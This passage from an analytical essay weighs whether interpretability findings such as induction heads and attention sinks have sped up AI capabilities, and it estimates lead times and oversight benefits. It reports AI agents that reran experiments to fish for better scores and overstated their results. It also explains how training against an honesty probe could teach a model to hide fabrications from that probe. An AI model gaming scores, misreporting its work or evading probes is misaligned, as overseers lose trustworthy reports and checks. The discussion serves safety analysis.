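Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, wanted to replace attention with something cheaper on long texts. They started from state space models, which read one token at a time and keep a running summary of fixed size:

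x_i = A x_{i−1} + B u_i

y_i = C x_i + D u_i

Here u_i is the current input, x_i the summary, y_i the output, and A, B, C and D are matrices that the network learns. The amount of computation grows almost in proportion to the length of the text. However, these models predicted text much worse than transformers did, and it was unclear whether this was due to their design or because people had spent more effort tuning transformers.

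To find out, the team gave small models two toy tasks based on the account of induction heads. In associative recall, a model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then "a", and must answer "2". In the other task, it must repeat whatever followed a special marker earlier in the sequence. The attention model scored 100% on both. The two existing state space models scored 86% and 78% on associative recall, where guessing gets 25%. On the marker task, they scored 36% and 7%, where guessing gets 5%.

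Fu and colleagues concluded that these models lacked two abilities, remembering what followed a particular token and comparing tokens with each other. They built a layer called H3 to supply both. In simplified form it computes

output = Q × Long(Short(K) × V)

Q, K and V are computed from each token, much as in attention, and × is entry-by-entry multiplication. Short is a state space model that holds the last few tokens, and Long is one that can hold information for the whole text. When the model reads "a 2", Short still holds "a" as "2" arrives, and the multiplication stores "2" in Long. When "a" appears again, multiplying by Q retrieves the stored "2". H3 scored 100% on the marker task and 99.8% on associative recall.

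The team then trained several models of about 125 million weights on the same 50 billion tokens of web text and compared their perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.

| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| S4D, an earlier state space model | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces, another earlier model | 24.0 |
| H3 | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | 19.8 |
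| H3 with two attention layers | 19.6 |

People usually cite the last row, where a hybrid of H3 and attention beats the transformer by a full point. But a hybrid built on Gated State Spaces, which was designed without the recall tasks, beats it by 0.8 points. The 0.2-point difference between the two hybrids is small enough that a second training run might change it. The recall tasks clearly helped in models with no attention at all, where H3 cut the gap to the transformer from 3.4 points to 0.4. They helped very little in hybrids, which developers later adopted.

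The H3 hybrid with 2.7 billion weights reached a perplexity of 5.4 on a large public dataset, compared with 5.7 for GPT-Neo, an existing transformer of that size. A smaller hybrid generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a comparable transformer. That speed comes from the fixed-size summary, which state space models had before anyone studied induction heads.

*Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli et al., 2023) took the approach further by making the recall tasks harder, with longer sequences and more symbols, and using them to choose between designs. Its Hyena layer alternates multiplication with filters long enough to reach back over the whole text. The layer answered 97% of recall questions correctly on sequences of 131,000 tokens, where H3 got under 1%. On ordinary text, a Hyena model with 355 million weights roughly matched a transformer with slightly under 20% less compute. The smaller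 Hyena model saved less than 1%.

Both teams acknowledged the influence of this research. Fu and colleagues wrote that Olsson's paper had inspired their toy tasks. *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023), a blog post by the same Stanford group, Hazy Research, said that Hyena "would not have been possible without" several lines of work, including research on the mechanisms of transformers. Because that phrase covers a whole list of earlier research, it reads more like thanks than a claim that any one finding was necessary. Mckernon and Shovelain (2023), in *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, quote Hobbhahn and Chan's report that the researchers behind two capability papers had confirmed induction heads as a core motivation. Together, the acknowledgements and the designs show that the finding guided H3 and Hyena.

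The LessWrong post *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* made H3 the standard example in the safety community. The post concludes that H3 and Hyena would probably not bring advanced AI much closer, because this kind of architecture seemed unlikely to become the state of the art. Its author still took the case as proof that understanding can advance capabilities, a worry the author had considered mostly theoretical, and became more wary of publishing. A commenter replied that earlier papers had also credited interpretability, but that none, as far as they knew, had led to gains that lasted as models grew.

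### What became of the line

Within a year, the same group reported less favorable results for Hyena. In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained 17 models and found that the attention-free ones, including H3 and Hyena, still trailed transformers by up to 2.1 points of perplexity. Recall accounted for 82% of the gap on average, even though only 6.4% of tokens required it. On those tokens, a transformer with 70 million weights beat a Hyena model twenty times its size.

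The toy tasks had been too easy. Each sequence tested a single recall, at a fixed position, with a few dozen possible symbols, whereas ordinary text requires many recalls, at varying distances, with a vocabulary of thousands. When Arora and colleagues added a little attention, applied only where words repeated, they closed 97.4% of the gap. So the work on induction heads had identified the right weakness, but high scores on tasks derived from that work were poor evidence that the weakness had been fixed.

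Interpretability gave engineers a reason to think that a test as simple as associative recall mattered for language, but the test didn't come from interpretability. Arora and colleagues trace research on associative recall back to 1969, long before transformers.

*Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) made the more lasting improvement. Earlier state space models treated every token the same way, so they couldn't select what to store. Mamba computes B, C and the rate at which the summary changes from the current token, so it can store a name and ignore filler. The paper introduces this idea with two toy tasks, one named after induction heads, and builds its basic block partly from that of H3, which Dao also worked on. A Mamba model with three billion weights matched transformers twice its size and generated text about five times as fast as transformers of similar size. Gu and Dao describe the toy tasks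 as a source of intuition, so "guided" may be too strong, but induction heads at least helped inspire the design.

Developers have released large hybrid models that combine Mamba with other kinds of layers. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes a model family built mostly from mixture-of-experts layers and a later version of Mamba, with a few attention layers. Nvidia reports leading accuracy on reasoning tests and faster generation than similar transformers. The company used the same combination of layers for the models in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026).

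The largest open hybrid seems to have a different origin. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi team announced Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights. The newsletter arxiviq reports in *Kimi K3* that the model has three layers of Kimi Delta Attention, a substitute that needs less computation, for every layer of full attention. The same team's earlier report, *Kimi Linear* (2025), found that such a hybrid beat full attention in like-for-like comparisons on short texts, long texts and reinforcement learning. SemiAnalysis (2026) traces the substitute back through DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet to linear attention, a simplification of ordinary attention. That lineage does not include H3 or induction heads, and H3 itself had borrowed from linear attention.

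So the case study was too pessimistic about the general approach. By late 2026, some of the strongest open models combined attention with layers that need less compute, though companies with the strongest closed models seldom disclose their architectures. Moonshot says its new architecture, together with better data and training methods, made training about 2.5 times as efficient as it was for the previous model. Nobody outside the company can say how much of that gain comes from those layers.

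But the same history is also evidence that developers didn't need the research on induction heads to build hybrids. They could also reach hybrids through linear attention, and Gated State Spaces shows that a hybrid could beat a transformer without guidance from recall tasks. The research probably helped people understand why a few attention layers are worth keeping. Researchers are still studying recall, for example in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026), so it may yet guide a design more decisively.

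### Attention sinks

An attention head's weights must add up to 1, even when nothing earlier in the text is relevant to the current token. Trained models put the spare weight on a token that carries little information, usually the first one, which every later token can attend to. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that in a 15-billion-parameter model, 46.7% of all attention went to the first token, and 83% in one of the layers.

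This explains an odd failure in long conversations. A model has to keep the keys and values of past tokens in memory, and an obvious way to save space is to drop the oldest, which removes the sink first. If the sink held 83% of a head's weight, the formula for w spreads that weight over the remaining tokens, making each of their weights grow almost sixfold. The head, which had been adding almost nothing to the calculation, now adds a lot of irrelevant material.

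*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) proposes a simple remedy, keeping the first few tokens permanently and dropping only those in the middle. A model can then read and write indefinitely with a fixed amount of memory. The researchers also trained two models of 160 million weights, one with a special token at the start of every text to serve as the sink. The two learned about equally well, but the one with the special token needed to keep only that token permanently to stay stable.

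Among the cases with a published design, this is the one where the finding came closest to being necessary. Knowing where the attention goes makes the remedy almost obvious, and an engineer without that knowledge would have little reason to keep the first few words of a conversation. Still, an engineer might have found the remedy by trying different tokens to keep. The gain is also limited, because the model can't use text that has been dropped. Long sessions take less computation and are more stable, but the model doesn't get better at any task within them.

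Attention sinks have a weaker connection to gated attention, which does improve models. Qiu and colleagues, most of them on Alibaba's Qwen team, multiplied each head's output Y by a gate:

Y_new = Y × σ(XW)

X is the representation of the current token, W is a learned matrix, and σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1. When a head has nothing useful to add, its gate can now close, so the head no longer needs a sink. The team compared more than 30 variants. The table shows four versions of the 15-billion-weight model after training on 400 billion tokens. Their perplexities can't be compared with those of H3, because the test texts differ.

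| Version | Attention on first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| Gate that can close only halfway | 45.1% | 5.900 |
| Gate values shared by all heads | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| Separate gate values for each head | 4.8% | 5.761 |

The shared gate produced about 85% of the improvement while leaving almost a third of the attention on the first token. Even the gate that could close only halfway, which barely reduced the sink, produced nearly half. Removing the sink therefore can't be the main reason that perplexity fell. Qiu and colleagues mostly credit the flexibility that the gate adds. Without it, a head applies two linear operations in a row, which amount to a single limited one. The extra weights explain only a little of the improvement, since using the same number for more heads lowered perplexity only to 5.953.

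The gain was smaller in a different test, where the gate lowered perplexity from 6.180 to 6.130 for a model of 1.7 billion weights trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. The gate also allowed higher learning rates, including one at which the ordinary model failed to train, and added less than 2% to the running time.

Sinks seem to matter more for long texts. The team trained models to handle 32,000 tokens, then extended them to 128,000 by changing how they encode position. On a test of long-text skills, this change lowered the ordinary model's score at 32,000 tokens from 79.5 to 37.9, but the gated model's only from 79.8 to 72.9. At 128,000 tokens, the ordinary model scored 31.7 and the gated model 58.8. The team guesses that the ordinary model relied on its sink to balance its attention and that the extension upset this balance, but offers no rigorous explanation.

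The Qwen team found the gate through a broad comparison of variants and says it discovered that the sink had disappeared while explaining its results, so understanding mostly came after the improvement. The team does cite earlier work that used gates to reduce extreme attention and so make models easier to compress, which suggests that sinks and related oddities inspired some of the background work. Qwen released its sink-free models, and Kimi K3's full-attention layers also have gates, though it's unclear whether Moonshot took the idea from Qwen. In a parallel case from image models, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits the discovery of "register tokens", which also absorb spare attention, with improving vision transformers.

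### Steering and training on internal features

Someone who finds how a model represents a concept can also use that representation directly, without designing a new architecture. In steering, an engineer changes a model's internal activity while it runs:

h_new = h + αd

Here h is the activity at some layer, d is a direction that represents a concept, and α sets how strongly to push h along d. To find d for truthfulness, for instance, one can subtract the activity on a false statement from the activity on a true one. Comments on the *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* discuss two versions of this method: activation addition, which uses a single pair of texts, and inference-time intervention, which uses many examples. One commenter recalled that research on a model trained to play the board game Othello had inspired inference-time intervention. Christopher Potts likewise says that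 causal abstraction, a way of testing what role an internal variable plays, has improved steering.

Researchers have also begun to use such features in training, among them people at Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability. Instead of adding d while the model runs, they use a measurement of the model's internal activity as part of the reward. In a simple version, the developer first trains a probe, a small classifier that reads the activity h and estimates how likely it is that the model is making something up. The reward for each answer is then

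R = (score for the task) − λ × (the probe's estimate)

and λ sets how much the probe counts. This could be much cheaper than paying people to check every claim, and it could work on questions for which nobody has an answer key. A model that makes fewer things up is safer, and it is also more useful and easier to sell.

Some safety researchers fear that this kind of training will make the probe unreliable. Training changes the weights in whatever way raises the reward. It can lower the probe's estimate by making the model make up less, or by changing how the model represents what it makes up so that the probe no longer detects it. For example, if the probe measures activity along one direction and training moves the relevant activity into another, the estimate falls to zero while the model makes up as much as before. An overseer who relied on that probe would then wrongly conclude that the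 model was honest.

A developer can lower the risk by applying the probe to a frozen copy of the model as it reads the answers, because training can't change the copy's internal representations. The trained model might still learn to write falsehoods that the copy fails to recognise. Keeping other probes out of training and using them only for checks gives some protection against that too. Experiments are needed to find out how long these precautions keep working under heavy training. The answer matters more for deception than for ordinary mistakes, because overseers have fewer other ways to catch deception.

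Steering and rewards of this kind require interpretability, since developers can't steer or reward a feature they haven't found, but the same result may be achievable without it. For example, a developer who wants a model to make things up less often can also check its answers against documents or have another model grade them. Judging how much capability such a finding adds therefore requires comparing it with those alternatives at the same cost, not with an unmodified model.

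### The dispute over the record

Sceptics of this worry have fairly asked for one substantial, state-of-the-art advance that transparency research decisively influenced. In one online exchange, someone suggested Hyena, if it delivered what its paper promised, but it did not do so at scale. Mamba would be a better answer now because it is used in large commercial models, but a decisive influence is hard to defend when its tie to induction heads is a shared intuition and a toy task.

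Potts replies that the challenge defines the field too narrowly. In his view, every major innovation in AI grew out of extensive analysis of how networks learn and behave, much of it informal. He points to positional encodings, which mark each token's position in a text for a transformer. Researchers studied why the original scheme failed on long texts and designed better ones, which helped make today's very long inputs possible. He also cites an older example from the narrower tradition, a method Zeiler and Fergus built in 2013 to see which parts of an image a network responded to. They used it to find the best image classifier of the time. A commenter on the case study adds the examples of skip connections, which let information bypass a layer, and layer normalisation.

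Potts is right that analysis improves models, and his examples are better evidence of this than H3. But the more broadly interpretability is defined, the less the definition helps in judging any particular finding. Mckernon and Shovelain even count the Chinchilla scaling law as an interpretability insight that raised capabilities, though Hoffmann and colleagues found it by measuring losses, without looking inside a model. If interpretability includes all careful study of networks, then it has obviously advanced capabilities, but someone who has just mapped a circuit learns almost nothing from that about the risk of sharing it.

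The mechanism a finding explains is a better guide to whether it will make models stronger than the field it comes from. Induction heads, attention sinks and positional encodings all concern machinery that every transformer shares, so an engineer can build on them in any new model, but the circuit that leads from Dallas to Austin doesn't help anyone design one. A commenter on the case study drew a similar line between exploratory research, such as Anthropic's general study of transformers, and research aimed at a model's values. The commenter said that every paper that had used interpretability to improve capabilities relied on Anthropic's exploratory work, while the targeted work had produced activation addition. Another commenter objected that exploratory research aims at deep understanding and that it is unfair to judge it by quick applications. This is a good defence of the research's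 value, but it doesn't reduce the capability risk.

The public record is also biased in both directions. Researchers can easily credit an earlier paper that had little effect on their work, so acknowledgements probably overstate interpretability's influence. But companies can also use interpretability tools to find and fix the part of a computation that went wrong, and they have little reason to publish that. Mckernon and Shovelain also warn that AI systems could use these tools to improve themselves. This danger has no track record, but they note that GPT-4 had already helped to explain individual neurons in GPT-2.

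The small number of successes is less reassuring than it looks. As one commenter on the case study pointed out, few proposed improvements of any kind still work as models grow, so each failure is weak evidence about the next attempt, and a single success could have a very large effect.

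## Estimating the size and timing of the capability gain

Most findings that make models stronger save compute, so a new optimizer, a cleaner dataset and a change to attention can be compared by how much compute each saves. The compute-equivalent gain, s, is the factor by which a finding cuts the compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. If a new method needs half as many operations as the old one, s is 2.

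*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) treats the gain as a function of compute, f(C). Training with the new method on compute C/f(C) gives the same performance as training with the old method on compute C. The number s is the value of f at one chosen C. Timing depends on the value of f at the scale of the models that leading developers are about to train, and few people outside those companies can afford to measure it there.

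### Measuring the gain

A researcher with a modest budget can measure s on smaller models and look for a trend.

1. Train models of several sizes with the old method, tuning the learning rate and other settings at each size, and fit a curve of loss against compute.
2. Train models of the same sizes with the finding, and tune them just as carefully.
3. For each new model, use the curve to work out how much compute the old method would have needed to reach the same loss. Divide that by the compute the new model used.

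If a new model used 1.0 × 10²⁰ operations and the old method would have needed 1.3 × 10²⁰, s is 1.3 at that size.

The differences in loss can be tiny. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a finding with s = 1.1 lowers the loss by about 0.025 in a model of 130 million weights trained on 20 tokens per weight, but by less than 0.003 in a model the size of Chinchilla. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) ignored improvements of 0.003 or less when tuning models. A single pair of large runs could therefore easily miss a 10% saving that would be worth millions of dollars to a big developer.

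Loss is also the wrong measure for some findings. Keeping the attention sink in memory makes long conversations stable but barely changes the loss on ordinary text, so s measured by loss would be about 1. Gundlach and colleagues mention other improvements that counting operations misses, such as faster ways of computing attention and training a model to follow instructions. Someone with a finding like this should measure s on a task the finding affects and name the task, because the gain there may be much larger than the gain in general ability.

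### From a gain to months

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, so a finding with s = 2 does as much for a developer as twice the chips. Efficiency also improves without the finding, by some factor g each year. After t years it has improved by g^t, so ordinary progress catches up with the finding when g^t = s. Solving for t and converting to months gives the lead time, which is how much earlier a capability arrives because of the finding:

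lead time = 12 · ln(s) / ln(g)

If g is 3, a 10% gain (s = 1.1) is worth 12 × 0.095 / 1.099, or about one month. A doubling is worth about seven and a half months, and a tenfold gain just over two years. A larger g shortens all of these times, because a faster-moving field catches up with any finding sooner.

For most findings, these figures are upper limits. The formula assumes that a developer without the finding would wait for better methods while using the same amount of compute, but the developer would probably also buy more chips. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, says that compute is tripling every year. If g is also 3, effective compute grows ninefold a year and the lead times halve, to about two weeks for a 10% gain and just under four months for a doubling.

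Slow adoption and the chance that someone else finds the same thing both shorten the lead further. A laboratory can't easily change the learning rule in a run that has already started, and Chan and colleagues note that a training run can take three months or more. If a laboratory starts using a finding six months from now, and would otherwise have had an equivalent from elsewhere in nine months, no capability arrives more than three months early, however large s is. Capabilities that are years away don't arrive any earlier, unless the finding has led to other findings in the meantime.

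The gains from different methods also overlap. Gundlach and colleagues measured several improvements separately and multiplied the results, which predicted a combined gain of 21.7 times. When they trained a model with all the improvements at once, the gain was 7.9 times. On a logarithmic scale, which is the relevant one for lead time, a third of the expected gain was missing. If a new finding lost the same share when a developer combined it with existing improvements, a measured doubling would shrink to a gain of 1.6 times, and the lead time would be about five months instead of seven and a half.

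A finding can still exceed the limit. Hyperparameter transfer, for example, lets later experiments use less compute, so it may raise g as well as add a one-off s. The gain may also be larger in big models than in the small ones used to measure it.

The formula can also badly overstate the lead, as it does with distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter from a research group that tracks AI trends, gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. The formula counts this as a gain of about 33 times, or more than three years of lead at g = 3. But DistilBERT could not exist before its teacher did, so it brought no new capability forward. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, lists this as a limit of effective compute, which doesn't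 distinguish between making an existing capability cheaper and reaching a new one. Cheaper copies can still be dangerous. If a model can help a novice build a weapon, a method that cuts the cost of training a similar model shortens the time before many more people can build such weapons.

### How fast methods improve

Nobody knows g very precisely. Researchers usually estimate it from published models. Gundlach and colleagues report that in computer vision, the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark 2012 image classifier, fell 44-fold in seven years, or by a factor of about 1.7 a year. For language models, Ho and colleagues (2024) analysed hundreds of systems and concluded that the compute needed for a given performance halved every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That makes g about 2.8, and the total gain about 22,000-fold.

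The Epoch AI newsletter describes weaknesses in two ways of making such estimates. The first tracks how the compute needed to reach a chosen level of performance falls each year. There are often only a handful of models at each level, and the results have included absurd figures, such as a 30,000-fold reduction per year. The second fits a statistical model that relates performance to compute and release date. The newsletter's author used this method in an earlier paper and had to assume that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time, which is plainly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that growth could be as much as nine times slower without that assumption.

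The newsletter's collected estimates have error bars that range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold improvement a year. None of the estimates fully counts gains from post-training, the further training that follows pre-training. With post-training included, the author's best guess is about 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that it is between 2 and 50, though the author admits this guess could easily change. A simpler comparison, between GPT-3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, gives a lower figure of two- to five-fold a year. The two models used about the same amount of training compute, but gpt-oss-20b scores much higher on MMLU.

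Gundlach and colleagues asked which inventions had produced this progress. They swapped components of a small modern transformer for older ones and found that most swaps changed compute efficiency by less than a factor of two. They then compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly poor loss, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Because the transformer's advantage grew with scale, they extended both models' scaling curves to the compute that leading developers used in 2023.

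By that extrapolation, methods had improved about 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. Switching from LSTMs to transformers accounts for a factor of 352, better balancing model size against the amount of training text (the Chinchilla finding) accounts for 3.7, and the other improvements counted account for 2.6. For a very small model trained with 10¹⁶ operations, the decade's progress in methods might have amounted to only a factor of 20, less than the improvement in chips over the same period.

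The extrapolation covers about five powers of ten, and Gundlach and colleagues admit that nobody has tuned large LSTMs well enough to be sure of the LSTM curve. They also ran no experiments on data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared both the models and the training data of 2019 and 2025. On what they call a naive reading, most pre-training progress up to 2024 came from better data. The Epoch AI author also thinks data matters a lot, partly because capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. If so, the capability gain from a finding about choosing or tracing data should be estimated at least as carefully as the gain from a new optimizer.

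These results also make it harder to say what g means. Suppose a developer trains a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each with more compute than the last. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the models' efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but that they are always about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers. The lead over LSTMs grows because the developer uses more compute, not because anyone has invented something new.

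In the lead-time formula, g should therefore measure how fast today's best methods are improving on a fixed amount of compute, since s compares the finding with those methods. Estimates of g measured against old methods may be too high. If the right value were 1.5, a doubling would give a lead of more than 20 months, so the seven and a half months for g = 3 would not be an upper limit. The value of g matters less when compute is also growing. If compute triples every year, the same doubling gives a lead of about five and a half months.

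| Yearly growth in efficiency (g) | Source | 10% gain | Doubling | Doubling, if compute also triples each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Illustration | 2.8 months | 20.5 months | 5.5 months |
| 2.1 | Gundlach and colleagues | 1.5 months | 11.2 months | 4.5 months |
| 2.8 | Ho and colleagues | 1.1 months | 8.0 months | 3.9 months |
| 10 | Epoch AI's best guess | 0.5 months | 3.6 months | 2.4 months |
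| 50 | Top of Epoch AI's range | 0.3 months | 2.1 months | 1.7 months |

The last column is the most useful for judging when the strongest models will arrive, because the companies that build them are adding compute. It also varies much less, so the uncertainty about g matters less there. The second-to-last column suits a developer who can't get more chips, such as a university or a company under export controls.

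*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only a developer who has enough compute to use them. A finding could then have no effect for years, until a developer has enough chips. The paper also suggests that developers may have found methods that suit large models because they were scaling up. If compute had stopped growing, they might have found other methods, in which case the past would be a poor guide to how fast g would fall.

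### How small tests mislead

Wen and colleagues' comparison of optimizers shows how an estimate of s can shrink. They tested eleven optimizers, including AdamW and Muon, on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion weights. Earlier papers had mostly claimed that their new optimizers were 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Wen and colleagues tuned each optimizer separately, changing one setting at a time until no change helped, and then worked out how much more text AdamW would need to reach the same loss. None was more than about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW.

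Many of the earlier comparisons used a badly tuned AdamW. Several papers copied their settings from GPT-3. For a model with 100 million weights, changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast, which matches the speedup claimed for most of the new optimizers. Some papers also compared models partway through training, but the ranking of two optimizers can flip as the learning rate falls.

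The gains that remained were smaller in larger models. The best optimizers were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at 130 million weights, about 1.3 times at 300 to 520 million, and only 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. At g = 3, a claimed doubling of speed would be worth seven and a half months, but the measured speedup would be worth less than four months for the smallest model and about one month for the largest. The largest models trained with Muon also did no better on standard benchmarks than those trained with AdamW, averaging 67.0% against 67.2%.

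Wen and colleagues used 16 of these runs to predict that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW in a model of seven billion weights trained on 20 tokens per weight. That prediction now looks doubtful, because several companies have trained far larger models with Muon and would be unlikely to keep using it if it made their models worse. Muon's advantage also grew when the team trained on more text per weight, as most companies now do. But none of this supports a gain as large as the doubling that Moonshot reported. Someone judging Muon in 2025 could reasonably have used a range from 1.0 to 1.4 for large models.

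In the same comparison, Soap and Kron, two other optimizers that treat the weights as matrices, were about as fast as Muon, and they overtook it when models were trained on the most text per weight. If nobody had published Muon, developers could have got much the same improvement from one of these, so publishing it probably brought the improvement forward by only a short time.

Small tests can also make a finding look less important than it is. Someone who compared transformers with LSTMs only in very small models would have measured a gain of about 8 and missed most of the advantage that Gundlach and colleagues expect at 2023 scale. They warn that some methods may do worse than existing ones in small models but better in large ones. A trend measured over at least a tenfold range of model sizes is much better evidence than one careful measurement. The gain from a new architecture may well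 grow with scale, because the architecture changes how the whole network uses its compute. A gain from an optimizer or a small component seems more likely to stay constant or shrink.

### When AI does much of the research

The lead-time formula takes the pace of research as given, but AI systems now do a growing share of that research. They could lengthen the lead by turning a published finding into a stronger model sooner, or shorten it by rediscovering a secret finding sooner.

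*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI that is relevant to both the size and the timing of the gain. Each AI agent had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access, and had to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. Epoch AI compared the results with SDPO, a method that people had recently invented and the models had never seen. In ordinary reinforcement learning for code or mathematics, a model learns only whether an attempt succeeded. SDPO, introduced in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), also uses feedback such as error messages, which show why an attempt failed.

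OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 devised a method that did not improve performance. GPT-5.6 Sol's figure rises to 35% on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower and seems to have been copied from earlier work. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it was doing so "purely to fish for better checkpoints." Their reports overstated the results. A laboratory that relied on such agents would have to spend researchers' time checking everything they produced.

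Epoch AI also tested newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, and gave Fable 5 the paper's text in a separate run. None matched the original result. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partly rebuilding SDPO, while Fable 5.1 tried to build it but stopped after several failed experiments. This part of the test is more relevant to deciding whether to publish, because it suggests that even a published method takes skilled work to apply. The evidence is weak, though, because Epoch AI tested only one method, a company would have its own researchers work alongside the agents, and newer models have since come out.

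Peter Kirgis and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different test in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. They gave agents the main questions from two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers reviewed the agents' versions and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. The agents ran hundreds of experiments without help, but dropped promising ideas too early and kept going with poor ones. The scores could be a little harsh, because the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers they were judging and may have preferred their own approach.

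Agents do better on a narrow problem with a clear score. METR uses one such problem, the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 improvements have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR very roughly estimates that each further 1% costs about $2,500 in people's working time. At that rate, a 10% gain would cost about $25,000 and a doubling about $175,000. A large laboratory can easily afford this, which suggests that rivals can often replace a modest gain with another of the same size. But the contest uses a very small model, and improvements that are cheap to test there may not carry over to large models.

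METR measured how much can be spent on an AI agent in this contest before it stops being better value than a person. For six models, the amount ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 sped up training by about 1% and 1.5%, and most of the others achieved little or no speedup. Improvements were hard to find because people had already heavily optimised the version the agents started from. The measure compares AI and human research by cost, which a pass-or-fail benchmark can't do, but it applies only to problems where someone can score each improvement quickly.

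A laboratory's own records could provide more evidence about real research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures that companies could track together, because each one is misleading alone. Tests of AI on research tasks give early warning, but most of them cover programming and leave out choosing which ideas to pursue. Randomised trials, which compare work done with and without AI, are better at establishing cause but take much more effort. Staff surveys are easy to run but unreliable. In an earlier METR trial that Kwa cites, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Headcount and spending show whether a company is replacing labour with computing, but not whether its research improves as a result.

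OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35% of those that involved launching one. The launching figure matters more for the delay between a finding and a stronger model, since somebody has to launch the run. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* breaks AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates how far AI has automated each, which helps show which steps still need a person.

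Counts of code are the easiest figures to collect and the easiest to misread. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa, whose colleagues at METR don't all agree with the calculation, converts this into research in two steps. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, a researcher's output rises by

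8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

Research also needs compute for experiments, which AI agents don't supply. Using another researcher's estimate of how much labour matters, Kwa calculates an overall speed-up of

2.8^0.55 ≈ 1.8

AI also tends to write longer code than people, and people use it to write code they barely need. Kwa allows for some of this in a central estimate of about 2.5 for researchers' output, which would make the overall speed-up about 1.7.

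If all AI research sped up by a factor of 1.8, ordinary progress would catch up with any finding 1.8 times as fast. At g = 3, the lead from a doubling would then fall from seven and a half months to a little over four. The finding could still do harm, because overseers would also have less time to prepare for whatever came next.

Compute for experiments could limit how far this goes. AI agents can run many small experiments with little compute, but small experiments gave misleading results about optimizers and transformers. If a laboratory has to test each idea in a large model before trusting it, more agents won't help much until it has more chips. Chan and colleagues say the evidence on this is mixed, and that better ways of extrapolating from small models might remove the limit. They want companies to report how they divide research spending between people, compute for experiments and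 compute for running AI researchers. A finding about how to predict large models' results from small ones would deserve particular care, because it could speed up every later finding.

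## Estimating what the finding does for oversight

A developer who reads about a better optimizer can try it in the next training run, but a finding helps oversight only after other people do further work. Someone has to build a tool from it, such as a monitor or a filter, and test the tool on problems with known answers. Engineers have to make the tool efficient enough to run widely, a developer has to adopt it, and someone has to act on its results.

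For a rough estimate of the result, multiply three shares:

share of problems stopped = u × c × a

Here u is the share of the model's use that the tool covers, c is the share of problems it catches there, and a is the share of those catches that lead somebody to step in before harm is done. The finding's benefit is the difference between this product with the finding and without it. Suppose a tool catches 95% of problems but is so expensive to run that a developer uses it on only 5% of traffic. If problems occur evenly across the traffic, the tool stops less than 5% of them. A tool that catches only 60% but runs on all traffic could stop up to 60%. A developer who knows which traffic is risky can narrow that gap by running the expensive tool there.

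### Where the time goes

Building a tool from knowledge of a model's internals can take years. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into breaking a network into parts, proposing what each part does, and checking the proposal. When a check fails, researchers return to an earlier step, and the methods for finding the parts still lack solid theoretical foundations.

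Testing a monitor is slow because, when it raises no alarm, either the model is safe or the monitor is missing a problem. Researchers therefore train models with a flaw they chose and check whether the monitor finds it. This takes extra training runs, and a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

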